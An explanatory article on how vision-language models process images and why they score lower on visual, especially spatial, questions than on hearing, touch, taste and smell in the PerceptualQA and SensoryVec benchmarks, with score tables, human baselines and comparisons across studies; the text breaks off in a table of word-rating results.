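# Why multimodal AI models handle visual properties worse than those of other senses

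## How a multimodal model takes in a picture, and what a test can measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers the language model can process. Given a photograph, chart or scanned page and a question, a VLM answers in words. "Multimodal model" is the broader term for any model that takes in more than text. Many of these now accept sound. For example, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes open models in five sizes, all of which accept pictures and three of which also accept audio.

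No model in that family has an input for touch, taste or smell, and hardly any multimodal model in general use has one. Such a model's answers about the skin of a pineapple or the taste of coffee therefore come almost entirely from text. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put written questions about five senses to models with and without image encoders. Accuracy was lowest on vision, by more than 30 percentage points in the best model, even though pictures should give vision an advantage over touch, taste and smell. Explaining this result requires knowing how a picture enters a VLM and what the questions tested.

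### From pixels to visual tokens

Suppose a user gives a VLM a photograph of a bowl of ramen with chopsticks to its right. In the open model that *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the software resizes the photograph to a square tile of 448 by 448 pixels. The image encoder then cuts the tile into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers, because each of its 196 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value.

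The encoder is a vision transformer. It processes all the patches together, using an operation called attention to update the numbers for each patch based on the numbers for the others. It outputs 1,024 lists of numbers, each describing one patch in the context of the rest.

Attention has no built-in information about position. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that, apart from its position code, a vision transformer treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies. The position code marks where in the picture a patch belongs, and it has two common designs. InternVL3 has a learned table with one entry for each of the 1,024 places, and adds the entry to the patch before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, rotates certain internal vectors of each patch by angles proportional to its row and column, so that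 the attention between two patches depends on how far apart they are. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, combines both. The code matters a good deal for the chopsticks, since mirroring it while leaving every pixel in place changed most answers about left and right in the models Cui and colleagues studied.

Next comes the connector, a small network between the encoder and the language model. It merges each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one visual token, the unit in which encoded patches reach the language model, and converts it to the length of list that the language model works with. The grid of 32 by 32 becomes one of 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the general formula. For a tile of height H and width W, patches P pixels wide and merging in blocks of D by D, the number of tokens is

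N = (H × W) / (D² × P²) = (448 × 448) / (2² × 14²) = 256.

Each visual token therefore represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A small printed digit, or a fingertip in a photograph of a whole person, can fall entirely inside one such square. A token is a long list of numbers that can hold a lot of information, but it preserves such detail only if the encoder has learned to record it.

Other models divide pictures into different grids. LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and passes on all 24 by 24 patches as 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL starts with 16-pixel patches and merges them two by two, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, according to *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026). Our tile would become 196 tokens in that model. Smaller patches record finer detail but require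 more computation, because each extra token lengthens the sequence the language model has to process.

The InternVL series cuts large pictures into several tiles, encodes each tile separately, and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture as one more tile. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces this procedure through the versions of the model. Patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder. If the bowl lies in one tile and the chopsticks in the next, the model can relate them only through the reduced copy or later, in the language model.

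The language model receives the 256 tokens as a single line, row after row, followed by the words of the question. Tokens that are side by side in the picture are neighbours in that line, but a token and the one directly below it are 16 places apart. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) lists this flattening among the reasons models answer spatial questions poorly. Some models compensate for it. Qwen2.5-VL gives its language model separate row and column numbers for each visual token, whereas the released InternVL3 numbers tokens only by their place in the line. The language model then processes the sequence as it would any text and produces the answer one token at a time.

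### How the parts learn

Most image encoders come to a VLM ready-made, from training with a different purpose. The usual method is contrastive training, in which an encoder learns to match each picture with its own caption rather than with other captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made the method standard with an encoder called CLIP. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. At each step of training, CLIP takes a batch of N picture–caption pairs, converts every picture and every caption into a list of numbers of the same length, and computes how similar each picture is to each caption. Of the N × N combinations, N are true pairs. Writing s(i, j) for the similarity of picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scale that the system also learns, the error for picture i is

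−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small when the picture's own caption scores far above the others. CLIP computes the same quantity for each caption across all pictures and averages the two. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared more than a billion combinations.

Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, so they switched to the easier task of finding which text as a whole belongs to which picture. To match our photograph to its caption, the encoder has to register noodles, a bowl and perhaps chopsticks. Registering which side the chopsticks are on helps only if the caption mentions it and another picture in the batch is otherwise almost the same, which can't happen often.

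*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) trains newer encoders on 40 billion examples, with a yes-or-no decision on every combination of image and caption in place of the choice among N captions. Because CLIP-style encoders lag at locating things, training also includes a temporary decoder from the start, which writes captions and predicts the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to reconstruct its own description of hidden patches.

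The language half usually comes ready-made too. Most leading multimodal models grew out of a language model trained only on text, as Zhu and colleagues observe. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical sequence. The team started with a SigLIP 2 encoder and the text-only model Qwen3, froze both, and trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures and similar material. They then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens that mix pictures with plain text. InternVL3 also starts from an existing encoder and text-only model, but shortens the sequence by training every part on pictures and text from the outset.

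In both cases the language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before it is given any pictures. InternVL3's training also scores the model only on the words it predicts, with the visual tokens as context, so information in a picture improves the score only where it helps predict the text that follows.

A newer design drops the encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model feeds squares of 48 by 48 raw pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication, with 35 million parameters in place of an encoder's 550 million. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes it and Inkling as the first large open models to handle text, pictures and sound this way. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise matching models from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. An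 encoder trained together with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand, so the separate contrastive stage was unnecessary. Models without an encoder answered visual questions worse, even when the researchers gave the language model as many extra parameters as the encoder would have had. The remaining gap was widest on printed text and charts.

### Three kinds of question

A benchmark can be "visual" in different senses. The test by Yang and colleagues includes the question "Compared to red, what is the hue of burgundy?" (the correct option is "more purplish"). The question is about a visible property, but the model receives no picture and doesn't use its image encoder, and someone who had only read about burgundy could answer correctly.

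Alam and colleagues showed ten VLMs a photograph like the one above and asked, "Are the chopsticks to the left or right of the bowl?" Nine answered correctly, but a small Gemma 3 model placed the chopsticks on the left. Such an error can arise anywhere between patch and answer. The encoder may have failed to record the position, the connector may have lost it, or the language model may have received it but based its answer on something else. This question concerns a spatial relation, meaning how things are positioned relative to one another, but a question about a picture can also concern a colour or a word on a sign.

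Mental imagery tasks require the model to imagine a figure and change it without seeing it. Yang and colleagues ask what shape results when someone folds a rectangle so that its top and bottom edges meet. Reaching the answer, another rectangle, takes a geometric transformation, which is a change such as rotating, mirroring, folding or cutting. Some tests do show the starting figure, so a model can fail at reading the figure or at changing it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

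The low result for vision in the test by Yang and colleagues comes from written questions and mental imagery tasks. The visual part has two sets of questions on colour and three on geometry, symbols and the body, all without pictures, so the image encoder cannot have misread anything during the test. If the encoder caused the low result, it must have done so during training, by affecting what the language model learned from pictures.

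### What a score can show

The chance level is the accuracy that pure guessing would reach, which is 50% with two options, 25% with the four that Yang and colleagues offer, and 20% with five. A model can score above chance without solving the task. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model got every multiple-choice question on volume right without the pictures, where chance was 20%, because the fixed layout of the questions revealed the answers.

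A human baseline is the accuracy of people on the same questions. Yang and colleagues recruited seven graduate students, collected two independent answers to each question and measured a baseline of 86%. On one set of colour questions, the students matched the answer key only 66% of the time, so a model's errors there may be partly due to the questions. Seven students from one university community are also a narrow sample.

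The blank-image control repeats a question with the picture removed or blank, to see whether the answer depended on it. It mainly targets the language prior, a tendency to give the answer that is common in text, whatever the picture shows. For example, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reports that a VLM shown a photograph of bananas that are visibly not yellow may still answer "yellow". When a test is sound, accuracy falls sharply without the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5–9% without it. On some of the 3D tasks just mentioned, however, scores barely moved, while on others they fell by up to 60 points. *DatBench* (2026) used the control to filter its questions. It ran 27 models on the text alone and removed the questions they could answer without the picture, with a stricter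 threshold where guessing is easy.

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal numbers, to show that the information is there. *CueClash* (2026) tested true-or-false statements about 3D relations in pictures where a familiar depth cue points the wrong way. A probe recovered the truth in 65.8% of cases, while the VLM's own answers were right in 51.0%, so some of the information had reached the language model and gone unused. It is risky, though, to infer from a probe's success that the model uses the information. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe could read above and below more accurately than left and right (94% against 85%), yet only the model's answers about left and right proved to depend on the picture. Probe scores also need their own baseline, because the same probes scored 55–63% when trained on randomly shuffled labels, above the 50%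 expected by chance.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. A large gain suggests that the model lacked practice more than capacity, although it may also have learned the question writers' habits. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on their own questions, and its score rose from 58% to 79%. That was still below the students' score, and fine-tuning did little for the open Qwen2 models.

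Developers build most VLMs on text-only models, so researchers can also compare the two to see what training on pictures added. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% on a spatial test posed entirely in words, while its text-only base, Qwen3-8B, scored 37.9%. The advantage is hard to credit to pictures alone, because Qwen3-VL's joint training also included a great deal of additional text.

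## A benchmark across the senses: SensoryVec and PerceptualQA

Yang and colleagues also compared VLMs with their text-only bases, to test whether training on pictures improves a model's embodied knowledge, meaning knowledge that people gain through their bodies and senses, such as how rough a pineapple feels. Their benchmark, published in November 2025, has two tasks. SensoryVec compares the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, and PerceptualQA is a multiple-choice test. The researchers ran 16 models on the first task and 24 on the second, 30 different models in all.

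### SensoryVec: word vectors

Language models learn what words mean from the contexts they appear in. *Big* and *small* appear in similar contexts, such as "this is a big ball" and "this is a small ball", so a model trained on text alone tends to give them similar vectors (the lists of numbers that represent them). Pictures could help to separate the two words, since a big ball and a small ball look different.

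To test this idea, Yang and colleagues collected adjectives for sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of bodily states such as hunger and fullness. They used reference works to match each adjective with a synonym and an antonym, making 349 triples such as *small*, *little*, *big*. Colour words have no true opposites, so they used a word with a distant meaning instead, as in *green*, *verdant*, *red*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted sentences with a gap that any of the three words could fill. After checking and correcting these, the researchers had three sentences per triple, or 1,047 in total.

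For each word, they averaged the token vectors in the model's last layer and then averaged the results over the three sentences. They measured the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A model passes a triple if

cos(word, synonym) > cos(word, antonym).

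Guessing would give 50%.

One triple is *undimmed*, *bright*, *dim*, with the sentence "The stars in the night sky were undimmed" and its two variants. A model would fail if its vectors gave, to use invented figures, a cosine of 0.71 for *undimmed* and *bright* and 0.78 for *undimmed* and *dim*, because undimmed stars are bright. Most of the models did fail this triple, with vectors that put *undimmed* closer to *dim*, which has a similar spelling, than to *bright*, which has a similar meaning.

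BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest with 72.21% (252 of 349 triples). CLIP, the contrastively trained encoder, came second with 71.06% (248 triples). GPT-2 was at chance with 50.43%. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word one fixed vector, reached 67.64% and beat every newer language model and VLM in the test except BERT and CLIP. Training on pictures made little difference in four of the five pairs of VLM and text-only base, where the two scores were within a point of each other. In the fifth, VisualBERT scored eight points below BERT.

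Most models also did worse on visual adjectives than on non-visual ones. Qwen2-7B passed 58.62% of the visual triples and 69.86% of the rest. CLIP was the main exception, with 75.37% on visual adjectives, the best visual score of any model, and 65.07% on non-visual ones. Three other models also did better on visual adjectives, but by only two or three points. Contrastive training may explain CLIP's result. Captions containing *bright* and *dim* belong to different pictures, so learning to match pictures with captions teaches the model to separate the two words. Few pictures would help it separate *salty* from *flavourless*.

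SensoryVec is weak evidence about sensory knowledge, however, because spelling and word frequency strongly influence its results. Yang and colleagues published a dozen triples that most models failed. Some pair a word with an antonym that looks like it (*sugarless* and *sugary*), and others pair a common word with a rare synonym and a common antonym (*dry*, *waterless*, *wet*). CLIP passed six, three other models passed one each, and the rest passed none. The two tasks also gave conflicting results on colour, which was among the weakest visual categories in SensoryVec and the strongest in PerceptualQA.

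### PerceptualQA: questions in words

PerceptualQA has 1,400 questions with four options each, all without pictures. Five subtasks concern vision and four concern the other senses.

| Subtask | Questions | Properties covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour attributes | 200 | Hue, brightness, saturation | The hue of burgundy compared with red |
| Colours in nature | 200 | Hue, saturation, warm and cool tones | The most saturated colour among jellyfish, raw eel, raw catfish and cooked shrimp |
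| Geometry and transformations | 200 | Number, shape, direction, size, position | The shape that a folded rectangle makes |
| Symbols | 200 | The same, for digits, letters and Chinese characters | The way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees anticlockwise |
| Body | 200 | Shape, direction, distance, speed, position | Whether the elbows are above or below the hips when the hands are behind the back |
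| Hearing | 100 | Volume, pitch | Whether frying or steaming fish is louder |
| Touch | 100 | Smoothness, elasticity, hardness, weight, thickness, stickiness, temperature | The roughest skin among persimmon, banana, pear and pineapple |
| Taste | 100 | Sour, sweet, bitter, salty, spicy | The least bitter of coffee, bitter gourd, corn and green tea |
| Smell | 100 | Fragrance, stench, particular odours | The most fragrant of eggplant, rose tea, carrot and potato |

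Yang and colleagues wanted questions that people can answer easily by imagining the situation but seldom write about, so they excluded plain facts such as the colour of an apple. To answer the question about the 7, a person pictures the digit, sees that the gap between its two strokes opens towards the lower left, turns it, and sees that the gap now opens downwards. A text-only model has to work out the answer from what people have written about the shape of a 7, and few have had reason to describe a tilted one.

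Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, suggested candidate questions. The researchers rejected most of them, often because they had no single correct answer. They kept a few after revision and wrote most of the test themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored highest on the finished test, but it led the next model by only a third of a percentage point, so any advantage from having drafted some of the questions can't have been large.

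Each model answered every question twice, with the options in a different random order each time, and its score is the average of the two runs. The models had to respond with a short record that gave the chosen letter before the rationale. This order probably lowered scores on questions that need several steps, because the models of 2024 could work through a problem only in the text they wrote.

### Scores by subtask

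The table gives accuracy in per cent for the human baseline and five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B accept images, while Qwen-Max and Qwen2-72B are text-only.

| Subtask | Humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour attributes | 66.00 | 70.25 | 70.00 | 85.00 | 69.75 | 68.75 |
| Colours in nature | 88.00 | 75.25 | 77.50 | 74.50 | 69.75 | 73.00 |
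| Geometry and transformations | 89.00 | 57.00 | 51.25 | 57.25 | 45.25 | 51.00 |
| Symbols | 93.00 | 44.75 | 44.50 | 44.25 | 35.00 | 32.75 |
| Body | 90.00 | 52.75 | 54.00 | 44.25 | 44.00 | 46.75 |
| **All visual** | 85.20 | 60.00 | 59.45 | 61.05 | 52.75 | 54.45 |
| Hearing | 88.00 | 92.00 | 92.50 | 87.00 | 84.50 | 83.00 |
| Touch | 88.00 | 90.00 | 86.00 | 84.50 | 84.00 | 86.50 |
| Taste | 86.00 | 92.00 | 91.00 | 91.00 | 88.00 | 89.50 |
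| Smell | 90.00 | 92.50 | 94.50 | 89.00 | 88.50 | 91.00 |
| **All non-visual** | 88.00 | 91.63 | 91.00 | 87.88 | 86.25 | 87.50 |
| **All questions** | 86.00 | 69.04 | 68.46 | 68.71 | 62.32 | 63.89 |

All 24 models scored 20 to 42 points lower on the visual questions than on the others. The difference was 2.8 points for the students. The overall scores mostly reflect vision, because 1,000 of the 1,400 questions are visual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total, for example, is (1,000 × 60.00 + 400 × 91.63) / 1,400 = 69.04. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the students on the other four senses.

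Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest visual score of all, 61.05%. Much of its lead comes from colour attributes, where it scored 85% and the students scored 66%. The conventional answers to such questions appear in print, so a model trained on text can give them more reliably than a student who relies on sight.

Symbols were hardest for nearly every model. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.75% therefore implies that it could answer about 26% of the questions without guessing, compared with 91% for the students. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from chance.

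On the first run, there were some questions that no model answered correctly. In one, a rectangle with its long sides at the top and bottom is flipped about its left short side, and the model must say where the original bottom edge ends up. The correct answer is the bottom. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the top and justified this by comparing the flip to a door swinging on its hinge, although a door's bottom edge also stays at the bottom. The errors were not concentrated on any particular shape, digit, body part or type of transformation, and Yang and colleagues attribute them to weak spatial reasoning in general.

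### VLMs and their text-only bases

Four of the VLMs in PerceptualQA have a text-only base in the same test.

| Text-only base | VLM | Base score | VLM score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 38.25 | 41.64 | 3.39 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 42.96 | 45.64 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 49.36 | 51.00 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 62.32 | 63.89 | 1.57 |

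The four gains of 3.39, 2.68, 1.64 and 1.57 percentage points average 2.32. For the largest pair, the gain is about 22 questions out of 1,400. The average gain was 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on the others, so training on pictures helped vision a little more than it helped hearing or taste. The visual gain was uneven, averaging 4.8 points on the body questions and 0.6 on the symbols.

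The size of the gain also depends on the choice of base model. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct with plain Qwen2-7B. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B scored only 47.82%. Against this version, the VLM's gain would be 3.18 points, and the average gain over the four pairs would be 2.7 points. That is still small compared with the visual deficit of 25 points or more relative to the students.

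*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* presents a gain of similar size as evidence that training on pictures helps. On its spatial test in words, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.45%, 2.9 points above its text-only base model's 42.57%. The paper's explanation is that millions of pictures taught the language model something about space. The two studies differ more in interpretation than in results. The gain is real but small, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B still got more than half of the questions wrong.

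Other comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven VLMs with their bases on yes-or-no questions about written descriptions of photographs. If the description mentioned a dog, the question might refer to an animal, so the model had to use the fact that dogs are animals. To earn credit, it also had to correctly answer four control questions in which an unrelated word replaced the right one. Six of the seven VLMs did better than their bases. When the researchers tested only whether the models knew, for example, that a cat is an animal, most VLMs scored about the same as their bases. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures left the models' knowledge of categories largely unchanged but made them better at applying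 it.

The result was different for shapes. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line. They shuffled the lines, so that the four sides of one shape could be far apart in the code, and had models count the shapes of each kind. The models did far better when shown the finished picture. Given only the code, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did no better than their text-only bases, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, even with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also probed the models' internal activations and found no more visual structure in the VLMs than in their bases when the input was code.

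Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce, from the code, the internal state that the original model reached when it saw the picture. The training included no counting and at most four shapes at a time. Afterwards, the copy counted shapes from code better than either the original VLM or its base model in most settings, and the advantage extended to drawings with more than four shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the experiment tested only one artificial task. Still, the result seems inconsistent with the idea that the model had already learned everything it could use about shapes from text. Ordinary training on pictures had given the VLM a useful way of representing shapes, but the model did not apply it to text.

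*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports similar evidence from a text-only test of positions and structures on a grid. Training on images did not reliably improve the answers, especially in smaller models. Most models struggled to track directions as the point of view rotated, although the most recent ones were beginning to manage it.

### Fine-tuning, a Chinese version and the wording of the questions

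The low visual scores could also reflect a lack of practice with this kind of question. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the 1,400 questions, fine-tuned models on 1,120 of them and tested on the other 280. GPT-4o mini gained 21 points overall, mostly on visual questions. Its visual score rose from 50.96% to 75.96% and its non-visual score from 79.17% to 88.89%, which cut the gap from 28 points to 13.

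The fine-tuned model answered all 35 test questions on colour attributes correctly, although the students had often disagreed with the answer key in that subtask. This suggests that the model had learned how the authors decide ambiguous cases. It also improved from 16 to 28 correct out of 43 on symbols, from 18 to 30 out of 42 on geometry, and from 22 to 30 out of 46 on the body. These are large gains, but the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, so the results don't show how well the model would do on other questions about space.

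The three Qwen2 models' scores barely changed. Qwen2-7B fell from 47.50% to 45.00%, its instruction-following version stayed at 46.43%, and Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 47.86% to 48.21%. The comparison with GPT-4o mini is uneven. To save computation, the researchers trained the Qwen2 models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also trained these models to output only the letter of the answer, whereas GPT-4o mini learned to give both the letter and the text of the option. Either difference could explain part of the contrast, as could differences between the models themselves.

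A Chinese version of PerceptualQA gave similar results for the Qwen2 models. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 52.54% and its text-only base 51.72%, so training on images added 0.8 points, half of what it added in English. On the visual questions alone, the VLM scored slightly lower than its base (41.65% against 41.95%).

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the hard subtasks simply had harder wording, measuring question length, average word frequency, and the age at which people typically learn the words. The symbol questions averaged 23 tokens, the body questions 30 and the geometry questions 33. Questions about colours in nature were the longest by far, at 55 tokens, and models did comparatively well on them. The three hard subtasks used slightly more common words than the others, since questions about triangles, digits and knees need fewer rare nouns than questions about fish and fungi. People do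 not learn the words in the hard subtasks especially late.

The questions each model got right and those it got wrong differed in length by a statistically significant amount, but for most models the difference was only one to three words. For most models, the words in the failed questions were also more common, the opposite of what we would expect if difficult vocabulary caused the errors. This is probably because the hardest subtasks happen to use everyday words. The age at which people learn the words made no difference for most models. None of these factors can account for the 30-point gap between vision and the other senses.

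### The human baseline and newer models

The students answered a random quarter of the questions, 350 in all, split into seven sets of 50. The human score is therefore based on 50 questions for each visual subtask and only 25 for each non-visual subtask. Each student did two sets, which took 37 minutes on average. Agreement between the two answers to each question was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

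The sample is large enough to support the main result. With 250 visual questions, the standard error is around two points, and the best model scored 24 points below the students. The sample is too small to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better than people on the non-visual senses, where it led by 3.6 points.

A more serious limit is that the newest models in the test date from November 2024, and none could reason at length before answering, as many later models do. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) tested newer models on a task close to the symbol and geometry questions. Each of its 60 items gives instructions in words to imagine letters and shapes and to change or combine them. In a classic example from psychology, an imagined capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a J attached to the bottom, looks like an umbrella. The researchers wrote 48 of the items themselves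 so that they could not have been in any model's training data.

A hundred people averaged 2.85 out of 5 on this task. GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, both significantly above the human score, while GPT-4o, one of the best models on PerceptualQA, did considerably worse. The tasks differ. The answer here is a free description of a familiar object, so a model may guess an umbrella from its parts without tracking every position. Even so, we can't assume that leading models from 2025 onward typically have a deficit as large as the one Yang and colleagues measured on symbols in 2024.

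Much of the improvement comes from giving models time to reason. GPT-5's average fell from 3.35 to 2.04, well below the human score, when its reasoning was set to the minimum. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 3.13 to 2.77 when McCarty and Morales had it generate an image at each step and use it in its answer. Open models remained far behind, with averages of 1.58 for the text-only Qwen3 and 1.99 for Qwen3-VL. The difference between those two was not statistically significant.

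## Whether the weakness lies in sight or in spatial questions

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that models do worse on vision than on the other senses, but in their discussion they attribute the errors to weak spatial reasoning. These two accounts lead to different predictions. A model that knows little about how things look should do badly on all questions about appearance, including colour, whereas one that is weak at spatial reasoning should manage colour but fail on shape and position, even for shapes a person could feel with a finger.

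### The argument for a weakness in sight

The case that models are worse at vision than at other senses rests on three premises:

1. Models score much lower on the visual questions of PerceptualQA than on the non-visual ones.
2. People find the two groups of questions about equally hard.
3. The two groups differ only in the sense they concern, so nothing else lowered the visual scores.

If all three hold, the models know less about sight than about hearing, touch, taste and smell.

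All 24 models scored lower on visual properties than on those of the other senses, but people find the two groups about equally hard on average. Without the colour attributes, where the students often disagreed with the answer key, the students averaged 90% on visual properties, slightly better than on the other senses.

The claim that the groups differ only in the sense concerned is much harder to defend. To find the least bitter of coffee, bitter gourd, corn and green tea, a model needs four facts about familiar foods, all common in print, and one comparison. To find the shape of a rectangle folded so that its top and bottom edges meet, a model has to work out that the fold runs across the middle, that the width stays the same while the height halves, and that all four corners are still right angles. Few people write these steps down, so the model has to construct them.

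Yang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They meant every question to require reasoning about several properties. For questions about a single thing, such as a rectangle, they added a change so that a model could not answer from word associations. For questions about several things, such as foods to group by taste, they expected the comparison itself to require reasoning. But they concede that working out a changed state often takes more complex inference than comparing things, which they offer as one possible reason for the low scores.

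The extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because some of the spatial questions involve no change. One asks how many triangles there are in a capital A, and the question about elbows and hips describes an ordinary posture. But the published scores do not separate questions about changed shapes from questions about unchanged ones, so a general difficulty with multi-step changes remains a possible explanation, along with a weakness in sight and a weakness in spatial reasoning.

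### Colour and space scored separately

The table groups Yang and colleagues' published subtask scores into colour, space (geometry, symbols and the body) and the other senses. It gives average accuracy in per cent, with each subtask weighted equally.

| | Colour | Geometry, symbols and body | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 77.00 | 90.67 | 88.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.75 | 51.50 | 91.63 |
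| GPT-4o | 73.75 | 49.92 | 91.00 |
| Qwen-Max | 79.75 | 48.58 | 87.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.25 | 47.42 | 86.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.88 | 43.67 | 85.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.63 | 33.33 | 72.25 |

The students did best on the spatial questions, which were the hardest group for the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 4 points below the students on colour and 39 points below them on space. Its total visual deficit of 25.2 points breaks down as

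0.4 × (77.00 − 72.75) + 0.6 × (90.67 − 51.50) = 1.7 + 23.5,

so the spatial questions account for 93% of it. Of the 24 models, 23 scored higher on colour than on space. The exception was Vicuna-7B, which was not far above chance on either.

Colour scores also improve faster as models grow. In the text-only Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters added 23 points on colour, 13.5 on the other senses and 10 on space. Much of the colour knowledge that PerceptualQA tests is therefore available in text to a model large enough to retain it. Training on pictures helped colour only slightly more than space, with average gains of 2.9 and 2.5 points across the four pairs of VLM and text-only base.

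Fine-tuning also helped both groups by similar amounts, raising GPT-4o mini's score from 64% to 92% on the colour questions and from 43% to 67% on the spatial ones.

A smaller weakness in sight may remain. The subtask on colours in nature, like the non-visual questions, asks which of several familiar things has the most of some property. The students scored 88% on it, the same as their average for the other senses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.25%, 16 points below its non-visual average. The best model on this subtask, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 79.25%, 9 points below its non-visual average.

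The human score here comes from only 50 questions and has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The questions also use less familiar ideas. Recipes and food writing often mention bitterness, but they hardly ever compare the colour saturation of raw eel and raw catfish. A lack of text on the subject would produce the same result as a weakness in sight.

### What the human baseline controls for

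The students got 89–93% right on the three spatial subtasks, so the spatial questions cannot be simply ambiguous or badly written. The students averaged only about 22 seconds per question across the whole test, so the questions were not especially hard work for people.

The students who set the baseline and the models worked under different conditions. A student could imagine the folded sheet, or put both hands behind their back and notice where the elbows went. The rules prohibited AI tools, but the published procedure includes no ban on sketching or moving. The models had to answer before reasoning, which probably lowered their accuracy more on a rotated 7 than on a bitter gourd.

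Most importantly, the baseline can't separate sight from space. To do that, a test would have to vary the sense and the type of question independently. PerceptualQA compares familiar things in all five senses, but it asks about changed shapes and positions only in vision. Two invented questions show what is missing:

- A tune rises steadily in pitch, and someone plays the recording backwards. Does the pitch now rise or fall?
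- In the dark, you feel a key lying on your palm with its teeth towards your fingertips. You turn it halfway round. Where do the teeth point?

If a model failed on the key and succeeded on the tune, we would suspect a weakness with spatial questions that does not depend on sight. If it failed on both, that would suggest trouble with changes in general. If it succeeded on both and still failed on pictured shapes, the problem would more likely be its knowledge of what things look like.

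### Ratings of words, sense by sense

Psychologists used the same question for every sense in the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, for which 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 English words. They rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience each concept by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting and smelling, and through sensations inside the body. They also rated its connection with movements of five parts of the body. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's, usually by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

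Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They ran each model four times, correlated each run's ratings with each person's, and compared these correlations with those between pairs of people. The table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their spread. Zero means that the model agrees with a person as well as another person does, and a negative value means that it agrees better.

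| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
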